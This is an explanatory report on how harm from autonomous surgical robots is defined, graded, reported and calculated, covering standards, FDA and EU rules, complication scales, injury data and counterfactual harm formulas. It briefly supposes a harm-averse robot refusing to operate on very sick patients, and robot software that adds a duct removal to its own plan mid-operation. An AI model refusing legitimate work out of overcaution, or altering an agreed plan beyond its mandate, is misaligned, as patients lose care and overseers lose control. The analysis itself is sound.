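In the 2023 amendment, the IEC mainly updated references to other standards and revised the rules for indicator lights, which are now yellow for cutting and blue for sealing tissue. Neither change affects what counts as harm. The IEC has drafted a second edition, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), which was open for public comment until 28 August 2026.

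### Robots that make some of the decisions

For devices with some autonomy, manufacturers can consult IEC TR 60601-4-1, a technical report published as IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), which contains guidance but no binding requirements. The report divides autonomy into the functions of generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring. It offers three methods of rating a device's autonomy, one of which gives these functions different weights. Chinzei notes that the report has no way to convert ratings between methods and does not assign a level of risk to each level of autonomy.

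Chinzei considers one of the document's most important messages to be that more autonomy does not necessarily mean more risk. A robot that mills bone along an approved path could be safer than one that copies every movement of a tired surgeon. He also reports the document's finding that autonomy creates no new hazards but can create new ways for people to be exposed to existing ones. For example, scissors can cut the wrong duct whether a surgeon or a program closes them, but a surgeon who only supervises may lose track of what the robot is doing and fail to notice that it is about to make that cut. Chinzei points out that a similar loss of awareness has caused fatal accidents in aviation.

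The technical report therefore covers the operator's awareness, reaction time and ability to detect errors. In the bile duct example, a manufacturer would need to estimate how often a supervising surgeon would notice a wrong label, and how often she would then stop the robot in time.

The report's six worked examples include a machine for reshaping bone, a surgical robot under a surgeon's direct control, and a defibrillator. None is a robot that chooses its own cuts in soft tissue. In 2019, Chinzei thought the field needed more experience before a mandatory standard could include requirements for autonomy.

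### What the machine-learning guidance adds

Software that recognises tissue usually learns to do so from labelled images. In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, a technical specification on applying ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning, according to ISO's *Medical devices* (2026). The final draft, which the Slovenian standards body SIST issued as *Medical devices* (2026), adds no new process or requirements to ISO 14971. It describes risks from poor data, bias and overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. For instance, a model trained mainly on healthy-looking gallbladders might recognise the ducts reliably in similar patients but fail when the gallbladder is badly inflamed.

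The draft separates the performance a model must achieve from the criteria for acceptable risk. This distinction matters in surgery because a model could label 99% of the tissue in its test images correctly and still be dangerous if most of its mistakes involved the common bile duct. The draft also recommends choosing the performance target before testing starts, because developers who have seen the results may be tempted to choose a target their model meets.

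The word "risk" can cause confusion because general AI standards define it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while ISO 14971 defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A delay in launching a robot would be a risk under the general AI standards, but not under ISO 14971 unless it endangered somebody's health, property or the environment.

NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by a testing and certification organisation, praises the published specification for fitting into manufacturers' existing procedures, and particularly for its table of 15 hazards with possible harms and controls, which includes users trusting a device too much. The specification also has a scale of autonomy from level 0 to level 5. At level 5, a device works entirely on its own and continues to learn.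 The specification distinguishes periodic retraining from continuous learning, which is useful because a robot that changed after every operation might no longer behave like the one the manufacturer tested.

NSF's main criticism is that the specification lists concerns for manufacturers but rarely gives guidance on how much they matter or how to measure them. It mentions the number of patients needed for a test and the reliability of the people who label the data, but doesn't elaborate on either. Both would matter for a model that locates the bile duct. If experienced surgeons disagreed about where the duct was in a tenth of the images, the manufacturer would have to decide who was right before counting the model's errors. NSF also points out that the specification works best for models with a limited range of outputs and a definite right answer.

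The specification excludes large language models and generative AI. NSF thinks this boundary is unclear, because such models fit the specification's definition of machine learning. A robot might use a conventional image model to find the duct and a language model to turn the surgeon's spoken instructions into a plan. Its manufacturer would have to decide how much of the guidance applied and defend that decision to a regulator.

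### Who decides whether a risk is acceptable?

ISO 14971 does not set an acceptable level of risk. The manufacturer's senior managers must write a policy for deciding what is acceptable that takes account of regulations, other standards, current technology and the concerns of the people affected. The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends choosing the criteria for acceptable risk before assessing the risks, so that the results cannot influence the criteria. A manufacturer that meets a relevant standard can usually presume that the risks covered by that standard are acceptable, unless there is evidence otherwise.

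The EU Medical Device Regulation limits this freedom. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. They must also minimise side effects, and any that remain must be acceptable when weighed against the device's benefits in normal use. Manufacturers must support this with a clinical evaluation. For most devices that carry a significant risk, an independent organisation called a notified body reviews the evidence before the device goes on sale. The regulation sets no maximum rate for bile duct injuries or any other side effect, so whether a rate is acceptable depends on the evidence and the reviewers' judgement.

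In the United States, the standard depends on how a device reaches the market. For a high-risk device that needs full approval, the manufacturer must show that the probable benefits to health outweigh the probable risks. The FDA considers how large, likely and lasting the benefits are, how severe and frequent the harms are, what other treatments exist, and how much risk patients are willing to accept. It counts complications of the procedure as harms, including those from the anaesthetic, even if the device did not directly cause them.

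Many surgical robots have reached the US market after their manufacturers showed that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The FDA cleared da Vinci for general keyhole surgery this way in 2000. Comparing a new robot with an older device is quicker than fully weighing its benefits and risks. The comparison works better for a robot that copies the surgeon's hand movements than for one that decides where to cut, because the older device may have no comparable decision-making software. The FDA can refuse to treat the two as equivalent if the new technology raises different questions of safety.

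ISO 14971's definition of benefit came from European and FDA guidance, according to Medtech Insight's *Benefit-Risk Is Front-And-Center In Latest Revision Of International Risk Management Standard*.

A shared vocabulary lets regulators compare very different designs. A regulator can ask the makers of a surgeon-controlled robot and an autonomous one how often each robot could cut the common bile duct, how severe the results would be, and what they have done to prevent it. But the answers are comparable only if both manufacturers use the same scales. Manufacturers can count harms per operation or per hour of use and choose their own severity levels, so the same robot could pass under one company's policy and fail under another's.

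The manufacturer also carries out the analysis in advance and for a whole population of patients, so it cannot determine whether a robot should make a particular cut in a patient whose anatomy is unclear. The analysis can influence that decision only through features that engineers build in as a result, such as a limit on the arm's speed or a rule for handing control to the surgeon.

Regulators could make the comparisons fairer by standardizing more of what manufacturers report for each type of operation. For gallbladder removal, they could require every manufacturer to report the number of cuts to the common bile duct per 1,000 operations, whatever the cause, and the proportion of those cuts that led to permanent damage or death. Surgeons' rate of serious bile duct injuries would then be an obvious baseline, as long as the robots had not been tested only on easier patients.

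## How are surgical injuries graded and reported?

After an operation, surgeons grade any complications on a standard scale. If a medical device may have injured the patient, the hospital and the manufacturer may also have to report it to a regulator. The scale and the reporting rules use different criteria, so the same injury can be classified differently under each. If a surgeon cuts the common bile duct and repairs it immediately, the injury may not register on the usual scale at all, but it would probably count as serious under American reporting rules.

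### Grading a complication by its treatment

Surgeons usually grade complications with the Clavien-Dindo classification. Pierre-Alain Clavien and two colleagues published an early version in 1992, using gallbladder removal to demonstrate it. *Classification of Surgical Complications* (Dindo, Demartines and Clavien, 2004) revised the scale into the form surgeons now use.

Complications that need more drastic treatment get higher grades. The table shortens the definitions, and *Beyond body mass index*, a study of patients with bile duct cancer, gives fuller versions. The last column shows how often each grade occurred when Dindo and colleagues tested the scale.

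| Grade | Meaning | Example after gallbladder removal | Share of patients in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Needs only simple measures, such as painkillers, drugs for nausea or physiotherapy | An infected wound that a doctor opens at the bedside | 7.4% |
| II | Needs other drugs, a blood transfusion or feeding through a vein | A chest infection that needs antibiotics | 4.2% |
| IIIa | Needs a procedure without general anaesthetic | A bile leak that needs a drain | 0.8% |
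| IIIb | Needs a procedure under general anaesthetic | A cut duct that needs a second operation | 4.0% |
| IVa | Threatens life, with one organ failing | Lung failure that needs a ventilator | 1.6% |
| IVb | Threatens life, with several organs failing | A severe infection that shuts down the lungs and kidneys | 0.7% |
| V | Death | Fatal bleeding | 1.2% |

Some patients had more than one complication, so the percentages add up to more than the 16.4% of patients who had any. Surgeons add the letter "d" to a grade if the complication may leave a lasting disability, such as a paralysed vocal cord after thyroid surgery.

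Dindo and colleagues grade complications by how they were treated because doctors may describe a problem vaguely or play it down, but the notes usually show whether the patient had antibiotics or went back to the operating theatre. Descriptions also vary between hospitals, and one review they cite found 56 definitions of a leak from a surgical join in the gut in 97 publications. Dindo and colleagues dropped length of stay, which the 1992 version had used, because it depends heavily on how a hospital runs its wards. They also decided against using cost, partly because a complication that kills the patient may cost little. Patients' own ratings were too variable, since someone whose health has improved dramatically after a liver transplant may tolerate a complication that would upset a hernia patient.

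The weakness of this approach is that treatment depends on the hospital as well as the patient. Doctors might treat an abscess after bowel surgery with antibiotics (grade II), a drain through the skin (IIIa) or another operation (IIIb), and the choice may depend on whether a specialist is available to place the drain. Dindo and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It could distort comparisons of surgical robots, because the same robot could look safer in a hospital whose doctors prefer drugs to operations.

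They tested the scale on 6,336 patients who had planned operations at their hospital in Zurich between 1988 and 1997. More complex surgery led to more complications of every grade, and patients with higher-grade complications stayed in hospital longer. The median stay was 7 days for patients without complications, 14 for those with grade I and 53 for those with grade IVb. This is fairly weak support for the scale, since patients who need intensive care will stay longer anyway. There is better evidence that surgeons can use the scale consistently. In a survey, 144 surgeons at ten centres around the world graded 14 written cases, and about 90% of their answers were correct, with no clear difference between trainees and experienced surgeons. Real records are harder to grade than written cases because somebody first has to find the complication.

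The Clavien-Dindo scale also works less well in emergencies. *Applicability of the Clavien-Dindo classification to emergency surgical procedures* (Mentula and Leppäniemi, 2014) covers 444 emergency patients in Helsinki, 37 of whom already had organ failure before surgery. If such a patient is still in intensive care afterwards, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a grade IV complication or the original illness. Mentula and Leppäniemi therefore had to redefine grade IV, and anyone grading operations on badly infected gallbladders could have the same problem.

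### How the scale leaves out intended injury

Dindo and colleagues grade surgical complications, excluding two other kinds of bad result, sequelae and failure to cure. Sequelae are after-effects inherent in the procedure, such as being unable to walk after a leg amputation. Failure to cure includes cases where a surgeon leaves part of a tumour behind. After a gallbladder removal, the scars and the missing organ are sequelae. If the patient's pain continues because her gallstones did not cause it, the operation has failed to cure her. A bile leak is a complication, because surgeons can remove a gallbladder without causing one.

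*What Is a Surgical Complication?* (Dindo and Clavien, 2008) includes these exclusions in its definition of a complication, which is "any deviation from the ideal postoperative course" that is neither inherent in the procedure nor a failure to cure. The earlier definition used "normal" instead of "ideal", which left more room for opinion, since a surgeon whose patients often had infected wounds might come to regard infections as normal but could hardly call them ideal.

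This is a working definition of unintended injury, and it does not require anyone to claim that the planned cuts are harmless. But it works only if "the procedure" means the operation the patient agreed to. Losing a kidney is inherent in removing a kidney, even if the surgeon has removed the wrong one. The condition is especially important for a robot that can change its plan during surgery. If its software added the removal of part of the common bile duct to the plan, and the hospital graded the result against the new plan, the loss would count as a sequela.

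Dindo and Clavien were replying to a rival definition by Daniel Sokol, the ethicist who later proposed "first do no net harm", and his colleague Wilson. Sokol and Wilson defined a complication as an undesirable, unintended and direct result of an operation that would not have happened if the operation had gone "as well as could reasonably be hoped". This baseline is close to the competent operation that a court would use for comparison when a surgeon has been negligent.

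Dindo and Clavien objected mainly to the word "direct". If a patient with badly clogged arteries has a heart attack after abdominal surgery, it may be impossible to tell whether the operation or the arteries caused it, and a surgeon who has to decide may leave it out. Dindo and Clavien would record the heart attack as a complication whatever caused it. This is sensible if the aim is to miss as little as possible, but a list of a robot's Clavien-Dindo complications would then include some that the robot did not cause.

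The growth that the hypothetical robot Jasmine missed would not get a grade either, because Dindo and Clavien treat disease that surgery leaves unchanged as a failure to cure. They think hospitals should record such failures, but a hospital that looked only at the grades would conclude that Jasmine's operation had gone perfectly.

### Grading what happens during the operation

Clavien-Dindo covers recovery after surgery, so it can miss an injury that the surgeon repairs before closing the wound. ClassIntra, a newer scale, covers any problem between the first incision and the closing of the skin, including problems with the anaesthetic. According to *Reporting and Grading of Complications in Urological Surgery*, ClassIntra's developers based it on CLASSIC, a four-grade scale from 2015 that they had created by surveying experts in two rounds. They later switched to five grades to match Clavien-Dindo.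 The ClassIntra grade depends on how severe the event is and what treatment it needs. *Obesity Selectively Increases Intraoperative Risk in Left-Sided Colon Cancer Surgery*, which used the scale, describes grade 0 as an ideal operation, grades I and II as problems without lasting consequences, grades III and IV as more serious events, and grade V as death during surgery.

Adverse events during surgery are common. In *Appraisal of Intraoperative Adverse Events to Improve Postoperative Care*, 610 of 2,520 patients (24%) had at least one. But researchers often don't report them. *Clavien–Dindo, comprehensive complication index and classification of intraoperative adverse events*, a study of endometriosis surgery, cites a review of 46 surgical trials, of which only 41% reported intraoperative events and only 9% graded them. In the endometriosis study, surgeons treated 11 such events during surgery,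 and Clavien–Dindo alone would have missed all of them.

The table applies both scales to three possible outcomes of a gallbladder removal.

| Outcome | ClassIntra | Clavien-Dindo |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon cuts the common bile duct, notices and repairs it, and the patient recovers as expected | Probably III | No complication |
| Nobody notices the same cut, and the patient needs a second operation under general anaesthetic | 0 | IIIb, with a "d" if lasting disability is likely |
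| The operation looks perfect, but the clipped cystic duct leaks two days later and a doctor places a drain without a general anaesthetic | 0 | IIIa |

In the first two rows the blades did the same damage, but the grades depend on whether anyone saw it. A team that used only Clavien-Dindo could make its results look better by repairing injuries immediately, which is good for patients but hides how often the robot cuts the wrong thing. With only ClassIntra, the team would get its best grade when it failed to notice an injury. Software that reviewed the video after every operation could find cuts that everyone had missed, which would help as long as the people grading the operation had agreed beforehand to count them.

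### How often surgeons injure the bile duct

Serious bile duct injuries are so rare that only very large studies can compare their rates between surgical methods. *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* compared about 25,000 robotic gallbladder removals with a million laparoscopic ones, in which the surgeon holds the keyhole instruments directly. It counted a bile duct injury if the patient needed an operation to repair it within a year. After adjusting for age, diagnosis and other illnesses, the injury rate was 0.7% with the robot and 0.2% without. The overall complication rates were almost the same, at 20.5% and 20.6%, so a hospital that compared only those would have missed the difference in bile duct injuries.

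The robotic injury rate may be higher because surgeons use the robot for harder cases. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* tested this by sorting patients into risk groups. The robotic rate was about three times the laparoscopic rate in every group, and injuries were more common in low-risk patients who had robotic surgery (0.47%) than in high-risk patients who had laparoscopic surgery (0.33%). Differences in patients' recorded health therefore do not seem to explain the gap, although hospital records may not show how inflamed a gallbladder was.

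Inexperience is a more plausible explanation. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* found that 87% of the surgeons had done fewer than ten of these operations with a robot. It estimated that a surgeon would need to do 300 to 450 of them to match the laparoscopic injury rate. All three studies appear to draw on overlapping records of older American patients, so they are not independent evidence.

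Other evidence is more favourable to the robot. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a review, cites studies of several thousand robotic operations by experienced teams, with major bile duct injuries in 0.0–0.1% of cases. It also cites a 2025 analysis of more than a million non-elective operations that found no significant difference between the methods, and reports that surgeons using the robot had to switch to open surgery less often. Expert teams may be more likely to publish their results, but these findings fit the idea that a team's experience matters more than whether it uses a robot.

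The choice of comparison would matter a great deal to the maker of an autonomous robot. A robot that injured the bile duct in 0.5% of operations would have a lower injury rate than the average for robotic surgery in the American records, but more than twice the rate for ordinary keyhole surgery.

### What the FDA counts as a serious injury

Hospitals in the United States must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. Manufacturers must report these too, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines a serious injury as an injury or illness that meets one of these conditions:

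- It is life-threatening.
- It permanently impairs a body function or permanently damages a body structure.
- It needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent such permanent impairment or damage.

"Permanent" means irreversible, and trivial damage does not count. The device only needs to have been a possible factor in the injury, and user mistakes count as well as machine faults.

In a webinar for manufacturers, the FDA (2016) explained that serious injuries are often the hardest reportable events to recognise, and that a threat to life counts as one even if it is temporary. Deciding whether treatment prevented permanent damage can be particularly difficult, because staff have to imagine what would have happened without it. The FDA suggests asking what risk the patient would have faced, according to *Final Guidance Sheds Light on Medical Device Reporting Requirements*, a summary by the law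 firm Haynes Boone. A surgeon who presses a swab on a slightly bleeding liver has probably not prevented permanent damage, because the bleeding would have stopped anyway. One who repairs a cut bile duct almost certainly has, so the injury is serious even if the patient recovers completely.

Read literally, the condition about permanent damage to a body structure covers every successful gallbladder removal, as does ISO 14971's definition of harm. The condition has no exception for damage that the surgeon intended. Anticipated events are not exempt from reporting either, according to a summary of FDA guidance by RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy.

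Hospital staff presumably know not to report a gallbladder that was removed on purpose, but software that searched medical records for permanent damage would need an explicit test. It could compare the structures a patient has lost with those the surgeon planned to remove. The loss of a gallbladder would then count as a serious injury if the patient had come in for a hernia repair. A small piece of liver that came away during a planned gallbladder removal would also be outside the plan, but usually too trivial to report.

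### The EU's "serious incident"

European rules start with a problem in the device, called an "incident". According to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2023), this can be a malfunction, a decline in performance, inadequate information from the manufacturer, an undesirable side-effect, or a user error caused by the device's design. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to death, a serious temporary or permanent deterioration in someone's health, or a serious threat to public health. RegDesk adds that indirect effects count, such as a delay in treatment. The guidance has since had a second revision. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2023-3* (2026) advises manufacturers to consider what might have happened if nobody had intervened.

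This wording fits planned organ removal better. When a gallbladder removal goes well, there is no malfunction, the loss of the organ is not an undesirable side-effect, and the patient's health has not deteriorated. If her bile duct was cut and repaired, a manufacturer might argue that she is still healthier than she was with her gallstones. But the definition includes temporary deterioration, so weeks of illness after the repair could make the incident serious, however well she was a year later.

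The term "malfunction" is harder to apply to software that identifies tissue. American rules define it as failing to meet performance specifications or otherwise failing to perform as intended. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its software labels ducts correctly 98% of the time. A surgeon notices that the software has labelled the common bile duct "cystic duct" and stops the robot before it cuts. The manufacturer could argue that the error fell within the expected 2%, so the software met its specification and there was nothing to report. The FDA could reply that the robot was not intended to aim at the common bile duct. If the robot had cut the duct, the manufacturer would have had to report it either way, because serious injuries are reportable whether or not the device malfunctioned.

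### Fourteen years of reports on surgical robots

The FDA publishes the reports it receives in a database called MAUDE. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, searched more than 2.9 million MAUDE records for surgical robots using language-processing software and checked the results by hand. They found 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, including 144 of deaths, 1,391 of injuries and 8,061 of malfunctions. At least 118 of the reports concerned gallbladder removal. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, still calls this the most comprehensive data on the subject, although it is now old and the robots were under surgeons' direct control.

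Many of the malfunctions were mechanical or electrical. In 1,557 reports, burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into the patient, with 119 injuries and one death. Sparking instruments or damaged tip covers accounted for 1,111 reports and 193 injuries. In another 1,078 reports, instruments moved by themselves, failed to work or otherwise behaved in unintended ways, with 52 injuries and two deaths.

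Alemzadeh and colleagues also examined the causes given in injury and death reports up to 2012. Of 410 injury reports, 62% involved a malfunction and 7% a mistake by the surgeon or staff. Of 86 death reports, half listed the inherent risks of surgery as the cause, 7% listed mistakes, and nearly a third listed no cause. These figures reflect what people wrote in the reports, and about 98% of all the reports came from manufacturers and distributors. Hospitals are also less likely to report a surgeon's mistake than a malfunction to a device database, so the figures probably overstate the role of malfunctions.

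Even a detailed report may not point to a single cause. In one heart or chest operation, an electronic part failed and the robot stopped with an error that the team could not clear. The surgeon continued the operation by moving the camera by hand instead of switching to another method. The operation took a very long time, the gas that held the patient's chest open escaped, and the patient was injured. Someone could reasonably blame the failed part, the training or the surgeon's decision.

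Alemzadeh and colleagues divided the number of reports by the number of robotic operations, about 1.75 million. From 2007 onwards, there were roughly 83 reported injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations each year. But this rate is unreliable if many injuries go unreported. Hospitals that counted their own malfunctions found them in an average of 3% of operations, about six times the rate in MAUDE. Alemzadeh and colleagues therefore treat their figures as minimums, and warn that the data cannot show whether robotic surgery is safer than other surgery.

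Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Reports of all kinds rose from an average of about 550 per 100,000 operations in 2004–2011 to about 1,000 in 2013, while the rate of injuries and deaths stayed roughly level. Much of the increase may have come from people reporting a larger share of incidents, because the manufacturer had changed its reporting practices in 2012 and the press had begun to question the safety of robotic surgery.

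### The reports about TruDi

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the software. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, found that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in the three years before the change, including one of an injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were.

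In one report, fluid from around the brain leaked from a patient's nose. In another, the surgeon punctured the base of the patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain. Both are suing in Texas. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

Acclarent denies the claims and told the courts it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and the injuries.

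The increase from eight reports to 100 is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the AI made TruDi more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surgeons used TruDi in 2,000 operations a year before the change and 20,000 a year afterwards. Eight reports in three years would be 1.3 per 1,000 operations, and 100 reports in four years would be 1.25, so the rate would have fallen slightly. If surgeons had used it equally often in both periods, the rate would have risen about ninefold. We can't tell from the reports which is closer to the truth. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one event, and publicity or a lawsuit can prompt people to report events they would otherwise have ignored.

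Even a real increase in injuries would not prove that the AI caused them. A surgeon can damage a carotid artery during sinus surgery without a navigation system. To find out why an injury happened, investigators would need to know what position TruDi displayed, where the instrument actually was, whether the machine-learning feature was on, and whether the surgeon relied on it. They could then compare injury rates with and without the feature in similar patients.

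Reuters found 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, but only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. AI products can also have faults unrelated to software, such as a bad cable. Someone reported that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound scans, had mislabelled parts of a fetus. Its owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate a safety issue. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms, and concluded that the device had missed only one and that no patient was harmed. These are Medtronic's own findings, and the company did not fully explain what had gone wrong each time.

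### What recalls add

Recalls are a different kind of evidence about faulty devices, because they usually follow an investigation by the manufacturer or regulator. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had issued 182 recalls covering 60 of the devices. The most common reason, in 109 recalls, was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

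About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as roughly double the usual rate for devices that reach the market by the same route. The 43% is a share of recalls, and about 97% of the devices were not recalled in their first year. Many of the devices were also too new to have had later recalls, so the figure may overstate how common early recalls are.

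Devices without reported clinical validation had nearly three times the odds of a recall. That seems plausible, because testing on patients can reveal errors before a product goes on sale. But *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), a later study of 903 AI devices, found a much weaker link. It estimated a 39% higher risk of recall for devices with missing information about clinical studies, but the plausible range was from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high.

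A recall also does not mean that anyone was injured. A manufacturer might withdraw software after an engineer finds that it could confuse two ducts, even if no robot has cut the wrong one. A company that looks hard for such faults could have more recalls than a careless competitor but injure fewer patients.

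## Can harm be calculated?

Injury reports and complication grades describe what has already gone wrong. A robot choosing between two ways of freeing a gallbladder would need to estimate the harm from each in advance, and an investigator would want to know afterwards whether the patient would have been better off without the robot. In 2022 two groups of researchers published formulas that address both questions. The groups disagree about the baseline for measuring harm and about what counts as a cause, and some statisticians doubt that anyone should base medical decisions on such formulas.

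### How a causal model works

A causal model is a list of variables, each with a rule for how it depends on the others. In a simple model of gallbladder removal, whether the scissors cut the common bile duct depends on where the robot closes them and where the duct lies. A bile leak depends on whether the duct is cut and whether anyone repairs it. Some factors, such as the patient's anatomy, come from outside the model and stay fixed.

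To find out what would have happened otherwise, an investigator uses the record of the operation to infer the patient's anatomy, replaces the robot's action with a different one, and works through the rules again. Outcome statistics alone might show that leaks are more common after robotic surgery, but not whether this patient would have had one anyway.

The model also needs a utility for each outcome, a number that measures how good that outcome is for the patient. In the surgical examples below, 1 is perfect health and 0 is death.

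### A formula for counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, which serves as the baseline. For an action a in situation x with outcome y, and a default action ā, the harm is:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Here y′ is an outcome the patient could have had under the default action. The first factor is the probability of that outcome, given everything known about the case. The second is how much better it would have been than the actual outcome, or zero if it would have been no better. The sum runs over all possible outcomes. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

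Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. They assume that a patient's natural resistance to the disease is independent of her response to either treatment.

| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 50% | 80% | 80% |
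| Survive, but would have died untreated | – | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | – | 0% | 10% |

Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it. Half of the people killed by treatment 2 would have survived without it, so it harms 10% of all patients, or a fifth of those who would have lived untreated. Richens and colleagues say that doctors consistently prefer treatment 1, which is plausible, but they offer no survey to support the claim.

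Subtracting harm from benefit gives 30% for both treatments, which is also how much each raises the survival rate. Richens and colleagues prove that the average gain over the default always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. A system that maximises average utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in exchange for an equal extra benefit.

### Penalising harm

To make a system avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty, λh, from its score, U. The number λ is the system's harm aversion. If λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7, so the system prefers treatment 1, as the doctors supposedly do.

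Avoiding harm differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment, which has an uncertain return. The assistant can multiply her stake, make a trade that adds $10 whatever happens, or cancel the investment. An assistant that penalizes variation in the return never chooses the free $10. If the penalty is large enough, it shrinks or cancels the investment, because it treats market swings as if it had caused them. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant takes the $10, which can't leave Alice worse off. Similarly, a surgical robot that avoided all uncertain outcomes might refuse to operate on very sick patients, whose prospects are uncertain whatever it does.

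Richens and colleagues prove that a simpler method, training a system on ratings from clinicians who mark down harmful choices, cannot always produce the same caution. They call an objective "factual" if it depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome. Clinicians' ratings, survival rates and counts of complications can all be factual objectives. They prove that for any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make the best-scoring policy needlessly harmful, even if the system retrained after the change. Another choice would then be at least as good for patients on average and cause less harm. The theorem holds when there is a default action and two others, and no action's worst result is better than another's best.

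The proof uses two imaginary worlds in which every treatment has the same survival rate. In one world, a certain treatment mostly kills people who would have lived under the default, and in the other it mostly kills people who would have died anyway. A factual objective ranks the treatments identically in both worlds, so it must be wrong in one of them.

The theorem shows that such changes exist, but not that a hospital is likely to encounter one. The two worlds in the proof also produce identical outcome data, so a harm-averse system could not learn from that data which world it was in. It would need other knowledge, such as how a drug works or where a duct runs.

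Richens and colleagues also tested their method on a model that other researchers had fitted to trial results for aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The most effective dose was 19.3 mg a day. With λ set to 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, lowering the dose slightly could reduce expected harm by 90% while losing 2% of the drug's effect, or by 50% while losing 0.2%.

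In these figures, "harm" means only that a patient's symptoms improve less than they would have with no drug. The model does not include side effects. It also assumes that a patient who responds unusually at one dose responds in a related way at every other dose. Researchers cannot check this assumption with a trial that gives each patient only one dose.

### The default utility and the car that hits a fence

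Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead of a default action. It represents how well off the person could reasonably expect to be, and it need not be the result of any particular action. An action harms someone if it meets the first two of these conditions, and "strictly harms" them if it also meets the third:

- **H1:** The outcome's utility is below the default.
- **H2:** There is an alternative action such that doing this rather than the alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.
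- **H3:** The outcome is no better than what would really have happened under that alternative.

H2 relies on a definition of causation by Joseph Halpern, one of the three researchers. The simplest test of whether an action caused an outcome is to ask whether the outcome would have been different without the action. Halpern's definition also lets the investigator keep some other facts as they actually were when asking this.

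In the earlier example of the torn liver artery, the tear makes no difference under the simple test, because a burst aorta would have killed the patient that evening anyway. But the aorta did not kill her. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes the tear, she lives, so the tear caused her death. If the default is that she is alive, the robot harmed her, which is the verdict most people want.

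H3 matters in the researchers' example of an autonomous car. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead on a highway and would hit it in eight seconds. The car's design allows the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, so there is no time to alert him. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob less badly than the collision would have. The researchers assign a utility of 1 to Bob being uninjured, 0.5 to the fence injury and 0 to the collision.

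If the default is no injury, H1 applies. The fence also prevented the collision, so an investigator can hold fixed the fact that the car never hit the other vehicle. With that fact fixed, Bob would have been uninjured if the car had not turned, so H2 applies too. But doing nothing would actually have led to the collision, so H3 fails. The car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

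Bob replies that he could have swerved around the stationary vehicle if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option and he's right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The same dispute could arise if a robot calculated that the supervising surgeon would react too slowly, clamped a bleeding vessel itself, and damaged the liver. The result would depend on whether the model included "call the surgeon" as an option, and on how quickly the surgeon could have taken over.

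*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) measures harm by taking the lower of the default utility and the utility of the better outcome in H2, then subtracting the utility of the actual outcome. If several alternatives qualify, it uses the one that gives the largest figure. Because the formula takes the lower utility, failing to achieve an impossible result does not count as harm. For example, a successful operation that gives only temporary relief from a disease does not harm the patient if nothing better was possible, even if her default is full health.

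### One gallbladder removal, two baselines

Suppose a patient with gallstones would have a utility of 0.6 without an operation and 0.95 after competent surgery. A robot nicks her common bile duct, a surgeon repairs it, and she ends up at 0.8. These numbers are invented. The table applies Richens and colleagues' formula to them, treating all three utilities as certain.

| Default action | Utility under the default | Robot's result | Harm | Benefit |
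|---|---|---|---|---|
| No operation | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Competent surgery | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0 |

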